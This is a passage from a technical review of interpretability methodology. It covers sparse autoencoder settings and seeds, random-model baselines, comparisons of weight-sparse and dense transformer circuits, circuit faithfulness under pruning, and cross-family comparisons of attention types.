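Sweeping L0 shows how a score changes but not which value is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the right value is the average number of true features active in the language model. They tested this on artificial data with known features. In one test, the data had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50, while SAEs with an L0 of 5 or 18 mixed features together.

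An L0 that was too low did more damage than one that was too high. At an L0 of 18, many of the SAE's features were still correct, but at 5 every feature contained parts of others. An SAE with too few active features can reduce its error by adding to each feature a small amount of the others that tend to occur with it. If two concepts rarely occur together, it adds a negative amount, so a feature for French poetry might include a negative component for Harry Potter.

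This mixing misleads researchers who rank SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with exactly the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed features, so the standard plot of sparsity against reconstruction would favour the wrong SAE. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct features are not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them even if it starts there.

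How L0 changed during training also mattered. When L0 started at 20 and decreased to 11, the SAE still found the correct features, but when L0 started at 2 and increased to 11, the SAE kept many incorrect ones. Two SAEs with the same final L0 can therefore differ because of their L0 schedules, which a table of final settings may omit.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 indirectly. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space, and mixing makes these directions more alike. They calculate the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of feature directions:

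c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, this method selected an L0 that matched the peak in sparse probing performance. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

This creates a problem for automated interpretability scores, which usually rise as L0 falls. A researcher who tunes L0 to raise that score could get an SAE whose features are mixed but easy to describe. The evidence for a single right L0 is much stronger in artificial data than in language models, where Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the task.

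### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found that features depended on the seed in three language models and several SAE variants. ReLU SAEs were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at matched sparsity, so the usual ranking of these two variants also reverses on stability.

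The features that recur across training seeds seem to matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an SAE trained from another seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. They were not pure noise, though, because different SAEs often divided the same small region of activation space in different ways.

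Overall scores can therefore stay similar while the features behind them change. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that switching between two seeds had little effect on training runs across several layers and sparsity levels. The seed may still change a close ranking. In Chanin's 2026 tests, the best variant on nine benchmark scores depended on the seed. The main SAEBench grid has 252 combinations of variant, dictionary size, L0 and language model, so a suite of just over 200 SAEs has room for only about one seed per combination. Testing several nearby values of L0 can partly make up for this, since a lead across the whole curve is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

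### What a score earns without training

SAE scores are hard to interpret without a baseline score from a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to the same models with random weights. For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 features, then used each description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

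Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input for each token with fresh random noise each time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. The automated score therefore measures something real, but much of it may be present before the language model is trained.

A likely explanation is that a random network still preserves information about which word it received. An SAE can then find easily described features that fire on a single word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. This spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if the features become more abstract, while features in random models kept firing on only one or a few tokens.

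Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-1B using a different scoring task. SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than SAEs on the random model, but did much better at sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. On Targeted Probe Perturbation, the random model's SAEs scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, because the classifiers in that test were less accurate on the random model to begin with.

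A high automated score for one model is therefore weak evidence that its learned computations are interpretable. Subtracting the score of a random version of the same model would give a better measure, especially when the models being compared differ in size. The random baseline also depends on SAE settings, but Heap and colleagues got similar results on Pythia-160M when they changed the dictionary size and L0 and, in some experiments, used ten times as much training data. Their results are therefore less likely to be due to an unlucky choice of these settings.

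### Reusing settings on a second language model

When researchers compare two language models through SAEs, they may tune the SAE settings on one model and reuse them on the other. Feature extraction is then tuned for only one of the models, even though both use identical settings, so the second may get a worse SAE and appear less interpretable.

The penalty weight shows how. Suppose the second model's activations have the same structure as the first's but are s times as large. An SAE with the same features, each s times as active, would have the loss

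s²‖x − x̂‖² + λs‖h‖₁ = s²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/s)‖h‖₁)

If the activations are s times as large, the penalty is effectively λ/s. At ten times the size, the same λ has a tenth of the effect, so the SAE will use more features and will probably score lower on automated interpretability. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues prevented this by rescaling activations to a standard size before training. Rescaling does not make the best learning rate, dictionary size or L0 the same for both models. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that each model has a correct L0, even training TopK SAEs with the same k on both models could suit one model better than the other.

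Wang and colleagues list one set of training settings and penalty weights for all three of their language models. Their dictionaries all have 16,384 features, which is about seven times the width of Gemma-2-2B's activations but less than five times the width of Gemma-2-9B's. Using the same settings and dictionary size matters little for their main question, how two scores are related, but it would matter if someone used the results to rank the three language models.

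*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs fitted to neurons' activations in image classifiers with SAEs fitted to the neurons' contributions, meaning their effects on the network's output. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, features from contributions corresponded more closely to image classes than features from activations did. In a vision transformer, the order reversed. Melander and colleagues reused the ResNet-50 settings for the transformer after only a minimal search, so the reversal could come from a real difference between the networks or from settings that suited the transformer poorly.

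None of these studies measures the size of this asymmetry. Measuring it would require fitting SAEs to both models with shared settings, then with the best settings for each model, and comparing the gap between the models in the two cases.

### Findings that held across a sweep

Some conclusions have held across different settings. Tian and colleagues found that features were less sensitive in larger dictionaries, in all seven SAE variants and on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. In a separate set of JumpReLU SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline persisted after they accounted for how often features fire. But they had to exclude 51% of features at 65,000 and 79% at a million, because these were too rare or failed to fire on shortened examples. The measured decline therefore applies only to the remaining features.

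Karvonen and colleagues also varied a scoring setting, the number of features they ablated in their two tests of disentanglement. The variants' relative performance was consistent from 5 to 50 features but not at 500, so Matryoshka's lead in spurious correlation removal on Gemma-2-2B does not depend on their choice of 20 features.

Melander and colleagues ran the broadest sweep of SAE settings among these studies. On four layers of ResNet-50, they separately varied the sparsity penalty, the activation threshold, the dictionary size, the encoder size, the random seed and whether feature weights had to be positive. They then ablated the neurons most important to a class and checked whether accuracy fell more for that class than for others. This selectivity was similar across the settings they tested, and in every case it was higher in deeper layers.

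Individual features were less stable than this suggests. Different settings gave different numbers of features for a class, but the sum of those features stayed much the same, which resembles Gerasimov and colleagues' finding about seeds. Reconstruction was also worse when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had channels, when the encoder was too small, or when the threshold was 0.9 instead of 0.5. The main experiments used 0.9, so they were at the edge of the range that worked well.

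Melander and colleagues describe a sweep only for SAEs fitted to contributions. The sweep supports their claims about what those SAEs find in ResNet-50, but it gives less support to the claim that contributions work better than activations, because better settings for the activation SAEs might have narrowed the gap.

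## Are weight-sparse transformers more interpretable than dense ones?

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to a model that is already trained, but they can also train the model itself so that its parts are easier to understand. In a weight-sparse transformer, nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2025 that such a model's circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicts text equally well. That figure depends on choices made in training, circuit extraction and scoring.

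### Training with few nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code written by other language models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At many points in the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability.

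To find a circuit, they treat the model as a network of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running totals through which layers pass on information. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node gets a number called a mask and stays in the circuit only if its mask is positive. An optimiser adjusts the masks to minimise

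task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of keeping a node. Keeping a node is a yes-or-no choice with no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. A final search then finds the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

The main comparison is between one sparse and one dense model with the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size at a range of target losses, averaged it over their 20 tasks, and found a ratio of roughly 16 throughout. The result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15 as the target loss. But one pair of models cannot show how much the ratio would vary between training runs.

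Comparisons among the sparse models support the same conclusion. With total size fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. Wider models had a better trade-off between circuit size and loss. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says this suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. The research paper is more cautious, and says that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits interpretable is an unsolved problem.

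Part of the gap arises because circuit size is measured in edges. Suppose a circuit needs 100 nodes in one layer and 100 in the next, in both models. In the dense model every pair is connected, so the circuit has 10,000 edges. If 1 weight in 100 is nonzero in the sparse model and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, its circuit has about 100 edges. By this measure the sparse circuit is about 100 times smaller, although it has just as many nodes. Counting edges is reasonable, because fewer edges leave a reader with less to trace, but a lower count doesn't by itself show that the sparse model uses fewer nodes for a task.

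Another measure in the same paper gives the opposite result. Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two values, because they reasoned that an on-off feature is easier to explain than one whose strength also matters. With total size fixed, this change generally did less harm to models with more nonzero weights. The results were noisy, and some nodes had a clear meaning without being on-off. One, for example, had three levels, which corresponded to text outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list.

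The strongest evidence that people can understand these circuits comes from three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand, taking about a day for each. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the circuit for closing nested lists, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. That explanation implies that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make those mistakes, and so did similar dense models. However, Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and they describe no comparable attempt to explain a dense model's circuits by hand.

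### 256 pruning runs for each circuit

The extraction stage has eight hyperparameters, including the penalty for each node, the learning rate and the amount of noise in the starting masks. Gao and colleagues tuned them with CARBS, an automatic tuner that uses the results of earlier configurations to choose new ones. For every pair of model and task, it ran 32 rounds of eight pruning attempts, or 256 in all. With 20 tasks, that comes to 5,120 attempts per model.

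This tuning is more careful than in most of the SAE comparisons, which used one learning rate for every variant. The sparse and dense models got the same number of attempts, and the tuner could find different settings for each. The long search was also necessary, because much of the improvement came late. Some circuits might have kept shrinking after 256 attempts. A plot of circuit size against the number of attempts for each model would show whether one side still had more to gain, but the paper does not include one.

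Even with equal numbers of attempts, the comparison may have favoured the sparse models. Every search began from the same initial values, and if the researchers chose those values while working with sparse models, the dense searches would have started further from their best settings. The choice of method also matters a great deal. When Gao and colleagues picked nodes by their estimated effect on the loss instead of training masks, the circuits were much larger at every target loss.

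### A training recipe refined for sparse models

Tuning was less equal at the training stage. Gao and colleagues tested many variations of their recipe for sparse models and judged several partly by the resulting circuits.

| Choice in the sparse recipe | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Attention sinks, which let an attention head attend to nothing | Cleaner attention circuits, with little change in loss |
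| Attention heads with only 16 channels | Heads with clearer single meanings, by informal inspection |
| Keeping a quarter of the activations | A better trade-off between loss and circuit size, though keeping far fewer made it worse |
| Training on more text | Lower loss but generally larger circuits |
| A faulty schedule that made some weights sparse too abruptly | Correcting it made loss and circuits very slightly worse |

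The last row describes a programming mistake that the researchers kept after seeing that the corrected version did no better. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it is also tuning, and the usual count of configurations would not include it.

The paper reports a search over learning rates for every experiment, which presumably includes the dense models, but it does not otherwise describe how the dense baseline was tuned. For example, it does not specify whether the dense models had attention sinks, small heads or a limit on activations. One shared setting, AdamW's constant ε, could matter in particular. The sparse recipe sets it to 0.1, ten million times the usual 10⁻⁸, and Choi and colleagues found that the best ε varies enormously between tasks.

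The released material does not fill the gap. The guide to OpenAI's code, *circuit sparsity*, lists at least two dense models but has only "[todo]" where it should point to the exact training hyperparameters. OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, describes the release as model weights with "lightweight inference code".

The sparse and dense models also seem to have been tuned for different goals. Gao and colleagues refined the sparse recipe for both low loss and small circuits, but loss is the only criterion they describe for choosing the dense model. Many dense models could reach the same loss, for example a wide one after a short training run or a narrow one after a long run. If longer training enlarges circuits in dense models as it does in sparse ones, the wide model might have smaller circuits. Nobody has published a search for the dense model with the smallest circuits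 at a given loss, so we don't know how much of the gap would survive one. To close the gap entirely, the search would have to find a dense model with circuits 16 times smaller.

### A replication on short stories

In February 2026, Drori tested the claim on ordinary English in an independent replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on a collection of simple stories.

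| Width | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

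Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the sparse models' advantage on the pronoun tasks is not just a result of their having fewer edges to count. This is the best evidence that weight-sparse training reduces the number of parts a task needs, but it comes from tiny models with unequal numbers of nonzero weights. Drori also trained the sparse models together with a dense one, using extra components that translate between their activations, but expects this made little difference.

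Drori's replication shows how much circuit size can depend on one scoring rule. Gao and colleagues replaced each discarded node with its average activation, but Drori found that replacing it with zero usually gave much smaller circuits. The "he" or "she" task needed about 10 nodes with zeros and, according to Drori, about 100 with averages. This tenfold difference is nearly as large as the 16-fold gap between sparse and dense models, though the first counts nodes and the second counts edges. The change would have affected the dense model's circuits too, so it does not explain the gap.

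### Tuning for small circuits alone

Drori's main concern was whether the circuits were faithful. A search for the smallest circuit with a low task loss can select a set of nodes that gives the right answers even if the complete model gets its answers in a different way.

To test this, Drori changed the pronoun task into nonsense. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the right answer became "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No sensible model of English has a mechanism for this task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about a third as many nodes, so circuit size was somewhat informative, but a small circuit with a low loss doesn't prove that the original model has a mechanism for the task.

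Other tests compared the circuits with the models they came from. In one circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, while in the complete model the same head focused on the name. Another node responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the complete model. Someone who understood the circuit would therefore have been wrong about how the model works.

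The clearest failure involved the sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit could then succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed when the genders matched. All the runs used the same hyperparameters, so the explanation a researcher would have reported depended only on the seed.

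Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which divides a layer's input by its typical size. Discarding nodes shrinks the input, so the division enlarges whatever remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori froze the divisor at its value in the complete model, circuits became much larger at the same loss. Freezing made the circuits generalise better in the model of width 3,072 but worse in the one of width 1,024. Drori had tuned the pruning only once for each model and task, and notes that lucky or unlucky hyperparameters could explain the difference.

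A commenter on the post suggested a more general cause, that discarded nodes can cancel one another. Suppose three nodes add 4, 3 and −6 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 1. A circuit with only the first node gives that answer a score of 4, so it looks better than the complete model, even though the model's answer depends on all three nodes. Even 100 nodes have about 10³⁰ subsets, so a thorough search has many chances to find a convenient cancellation.

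The same commenter proposed a stricter test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an opposing optimiser chooses which of the others to ablate, trying to raise the loss as much as possible. A circuit passes only if it works whichever of the other nodes are present. The optimiser has to make one choice for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in single examples. Another commenter disputed the result on zeros and averages, reporting that zeros had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments. The disagreement is unresolved and may come from differences between the models or tasks.

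Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. But the flaw may not affect sparse and dense models equally, which could bias a comparison between them. Drori's sparse models are 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, so the search has many more nodes to combine and perhaps more chances to find a small circuit that the model doesn't use. Running the nonsense task on both kinds of model would test this, but Drori gives no dense result for it. Drori also suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

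More tuning does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If a researcher gives both models 10,000 pruning attempts and keeps the smallest circuit for each, those circuits may be the least faithful of all. Drori, for example, switched to zeros early on because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones.

### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied whether a person can understand individual weights, rather than circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places. Each description is a short program that checks nearby words, for example whether the current word is "import" or "from".

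To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (L_restored − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

Here L_full is the loss of the complete model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_restored is the loss with the weight partly restored. A second quantity, inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the description does not apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. In an invented example, removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the description does not apply leaves an increase of 0.0008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically,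 because it could otherwise pass just by being broad.

They generated 100 descriptions for each weight, kept the best, and retested it on new text. The strictest test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
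| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models came first in every column, and they stayed ahead when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the threshold, the number of descriptions or the language model that wrote them. Changing the language model moved the absolute rates by up to 30 percentage points. The ranking is therefore robust to changes in scoring, which is rare among comparisons in this field.

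The size of the lead is much less certain. For the two models trained on stories, the ratio of sparse to dense is 1.6 on the original text, 1.9 on one new sample and 6.4 on ten. The dense figure of 1.5% has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the last ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14. The strictest test is also harder for weights with small effects, because their scores are noisier, and the dense models have very few weights with large effects. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how dense models spread computation over many weights, rather than how easily a person could describe each weight. Testing the dense weights on more text would reduce the noise.

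Of the four models, the two trained on stories make the fairest comparison, because the other two learned from different kinds of text. Python may suit descriptions based on nearby words particularly well. But the two story models also differ in more than sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe them as sharing an architecture, but the sparse model in Drori's list that best fits their description is eight times as wide as the dense one and has about a third as many nonzero weights. They also do not report matching the two models on loss. The study tests only one trained model of each kind, so it cannot show how a different training recipe would have affected the dense model's results.

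The score covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. The score also depends on what the descriptions can express. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best description scored −0.98 when it could refer only to the current word and 0.83 when it could also refer to the previous eight words.

### Pruning a trained vision model

Pruning, which removes weights after training, would produce a sparse model with much less compute. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning has the same benefit, using DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the pruned models a little further to recover accuracy. Because extra training can change a model's circuits even without pruning, Zhang also gave a dense model the same extra training as a control.

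For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about that class. Circuits in the original dense model contained 15.0% of all nodes on average. When all the circuits matched their models' decisions equally well, those in the four main pruned models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. In a separate comparison, extra training alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. These increases are small, but Gao and colleagues found a decrease.

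The pruned circuits did contain about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, depending on how much Zhang had pruned, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights everywhere. The circuits' share of the remaining weights was no smaller. Zhang's results are a real instance of the invented example of 100 nodes per layer, in which the sparse model has a large advantage if we count weights but not if we count nodes.

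Zhang had tuned the circuit search mainly on the dense model, which could have made the pruned models' circuits look larger than necessary. To check this, Zhang tried three penalties per node on 20 classes and used the best one for each model. The dense model then needed 9.2% of its nodes, the 70% pruned model 1.3 percentage points more, and the 90% pruned model 3.3 points more. Only the 3.3-point difference was statistically clear. Better tuning therefore did not reveal an advantage for pruning, although Zhang retuned only this setting.

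Other extraction choices had larger effects. When the search processed all the images of one class first instead of in random order, the gap between the 90% pruned model and the dense one grew from about 1.5 points to 6.1. Zhang also prevented layer normalisation from enlarging the remaining nodes, as Drori had suggested. Without that limit, the pruned circuits were slightly smaller than the dense ones, but the difference was not statistically clear.

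Layer normalisation could also have affected the comparison by Gao and colleagues, but probably not in the sparse model's favour. When Zhang trained circuits without the limit and then froze the divisor, accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the dense model and 11.3 in the 90% pruned one, because the dense circuits had depended more on the enlargement. If language models behave the same way, freezing the divisor would increase the size of dense circuits more than sparse ones and widen the 16-fold gap.

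Zhang also ran a stronger check of faithfulness than measuring task loss. After pruning a model to 70% without further training, Zhang restored only the removed weights inside a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the model's predictions for the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore contained much of what the predictions for each class depended on.

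These results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because pruning a trained model differs from training a sparse one. Zhang suggests that training with few weights can shape a model's computation to fit that limit, whereas pruning only removes parts of a computation that developed without it. Training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation.

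### A different tool for the dense model

Gao and colleagues compared the two models using each model's own neurons and channels. A dense model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so this choice may make its circuits look especially complicated. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix W of a trained dense model as a product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. They then treated each column of A and the matching row of B as one unit when looking for circuits.

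They did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the nonzero values to recover accuracy. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model of about the same size from scratch. Both models had 26.8 million active weights and almost the same loss, 3.44 for the rewritten model and 3.45 for the sparse one. On two of four tasks, the models' circuits were broadly similar in size and quality. On the other two, ablating the sparse model's circuits barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. The rewritten model's circuits passed this test on all four tasks.

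This is a weak test of weight-sparse training, because Yan and colleagues built the sparse model to compare against their own method. Only about 68% of its weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' models, and it had no limit on activations. Yan and colleagues also chose circuit nodes by estimating each node's effect instead of by training masks, although Gao and colleagues had found that such estimates give much larger circuits. If the sparse model was already poor at the two tasks, ablating its circuits would also have changed its performance little.

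The result is more informative about dense models than about sparse ones. A dense model that looks tangled when described by its own neurons can have compact circuits after a researcher rewrites its weights, although the rewritten model only approximates the original. The 16-fold gap therefore applies to each model's original components. Gao and colleagues did not test whether it would remain with an extraction tool designed for the dense model.

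## What can comparisons of separately trained public models show?

Gao and colleagues trained both their sparse and their dense models, so they could pick a pair with the same loss. Most researchers cannot afford to train the language models they study, so they download finished ones whose developers have already chosen the data, tuning and design. Comparing such models can show that one is easier to analyse than another by some measure, but it rarely shows why.

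### Two kinds of attention

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) asked whether a model's type of attention affects how concentrated its circuits are. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to compute weights, then copies a weighted mix of those tokens' values. In standard multi-head attention, which the Pythia models use, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which the Qwen2.5 models use, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head, which saves memory when the model runs. Each key-value head serves six query heads in the middle-sized Qwen2.5 model and seven in the other two.

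Venkatesh tested three models from each family on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model is given a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Ann". In the induction task, it is given a random pair of tokens, then the first token again, and should repeat the second. The third task is recalling simple facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, most damaging first, and counted how many removals it took to cut the model's performance by 80%.

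| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Cannot do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper's text gives eight removals for facts, while its table gives one.)

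Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than model size does. If so, large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

### What else differs between the families

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, training recipe and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Testing three sizes per family does not separate the effects of these factors from the effect of attention, because models in the same family share the same choices. The six models therefore provide only two independent observations about attention.

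The scoring differed too. On the facts, Pythia models completed plain statements, while Qwen2.5 models were prompted in a question-and-answer format. The "shared" facts were those that every model in a family got right, which left 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5, so the two families were tested on different sets.

Pythia-6.9B needed 4 removals on the facts it knew and 93 on the shared ones. Venkatesh takes this as a sign that multi-head circuits are less stable, since Qwen2.5's results did not change. But the switch to shared facts was a much bigger change for Pythia, because it kept only 24% of the facts Pythia-6.9B knew, compared with 70% of those Qwen2.5-7B knew.

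The unit of removal also favours Qwen2.5. Removing one head from Pythia disables one query head, but removing a key-value head from Qwen2.5 disrupts all six or seven query heads that share it. This table converts the Qwen2.5 counts into query heads, assuming that each removal took out a different key-value head:

| Task | Heads removed, Pythia | Key-value heads removed, Qwen2.5 | Query heads disrupted, Qwen2.5 |
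|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 to 5 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Induction | 22 and 28 | 2 to 6 | 14, 36 and 42 |
| Shared facts | 50 to 135 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

When removals are counted in query heads, Pythia needs fewer on the indirect object task, the families overlap on induction, and Qwen2.5 keeps a clear advantage only on facts. Counting key-value heads may suit someone who wants to switch a behaviour off, but tracing the computation still requires explaining all the query heads.

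The facts result has another possible explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same first-layer head ranked highest for both indirect objects and facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks share a key-value head, also in the first layer. If a component matters this much to two unrelated tasks, the model may need it for nearly all text. Removing it would then break the model in general without revealing a compact circuit for facts. Venkatesh's controls removed heads in other layers and did no harm, but that does not rule out this explanation. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text without the head would test it.

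### The experiment that would isolate attention

Venkatesh acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate architecture from training, and says that isolating the effect would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. A researcher would train both versions on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer, from several seeds, and tune the learning rate separately for each. Grouped-query attention has fewer weights, so the researcher would also have to decide whether to make up the difference elsewhere in the model. Training versions with, say, 32, 8, 4 and 1 key-value heads would make the test stronger, because circuits should become more concentrated with each reduction if sharing heads is the cause.

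With the existing models, a researcher could make extraction and scoring more comparable by removing Pythia's heads in blocks of six or seven, using one prompt format, and testing only facts that all six models know. The models would still differ in how they were trained.

### One method on six families

Another way to reduce the confound is to compare more families. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library, CircuitKIT, and test it on models from six families. They used one discovery method, EAP-IG, which estimates each component's importance from gradients, and kept the top 70% of components as the circuit for every model.

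They then scored each circuit in two ways, with a score of 1 meaning that the circuit does as well as the complete model. A patching test, which swaps in activations from a contrasting prompt, gave all the models similar scores, between 0.91 and 1.00. A stricter test, which sets every component outside the circuit to zero, gave widely varying scores. The second task was to complete a year so that it comes later than another year.

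| Model | Indirect object, zeros | Later year, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.542 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.346 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.244 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.799 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both use grouped-query attention, but on both tasks one scored below Pythia and the other above it. This shows how much two model families with the same type of attention can differ for other reasons. It doesn't refute Venkatesh, because keeping 70% of a model tests something different from removing its most important heads.

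Seth and colleagues do not rank the families by interpretability, and their results show why doing so would be risky. On the indirect object task, Llama's circuit had the second-lowest score with zeros, but it scored 7.2 times as high as a random circuit of the same size, compared with 3.4 times for Pythia's and 1.2 times for Gemma's.

### Uniform settings and fair settings

Seth and colleagues ran all six models with "no family-specific tuning", so every model got the same settings. But settings are fair only if they lower each model's score by about the same amount relative to its own best settings. Researchers can't change the training settings of a finished model, but the extraction and scoring settings can still suit one model better than another.

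Keeping 70% of the components, for example, leaves 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. Another model might do the task well with 40% of its components or need 85%, and a single cut-off cannot show which. Setting activations to zero can also be unfair to some models. It changes little if a component's activation is normally close to zero, but disturbs everything downstream if the activation is normally far from zero. A model with many components whose activations are far from zero will get a low score even if the method found the right circuit.

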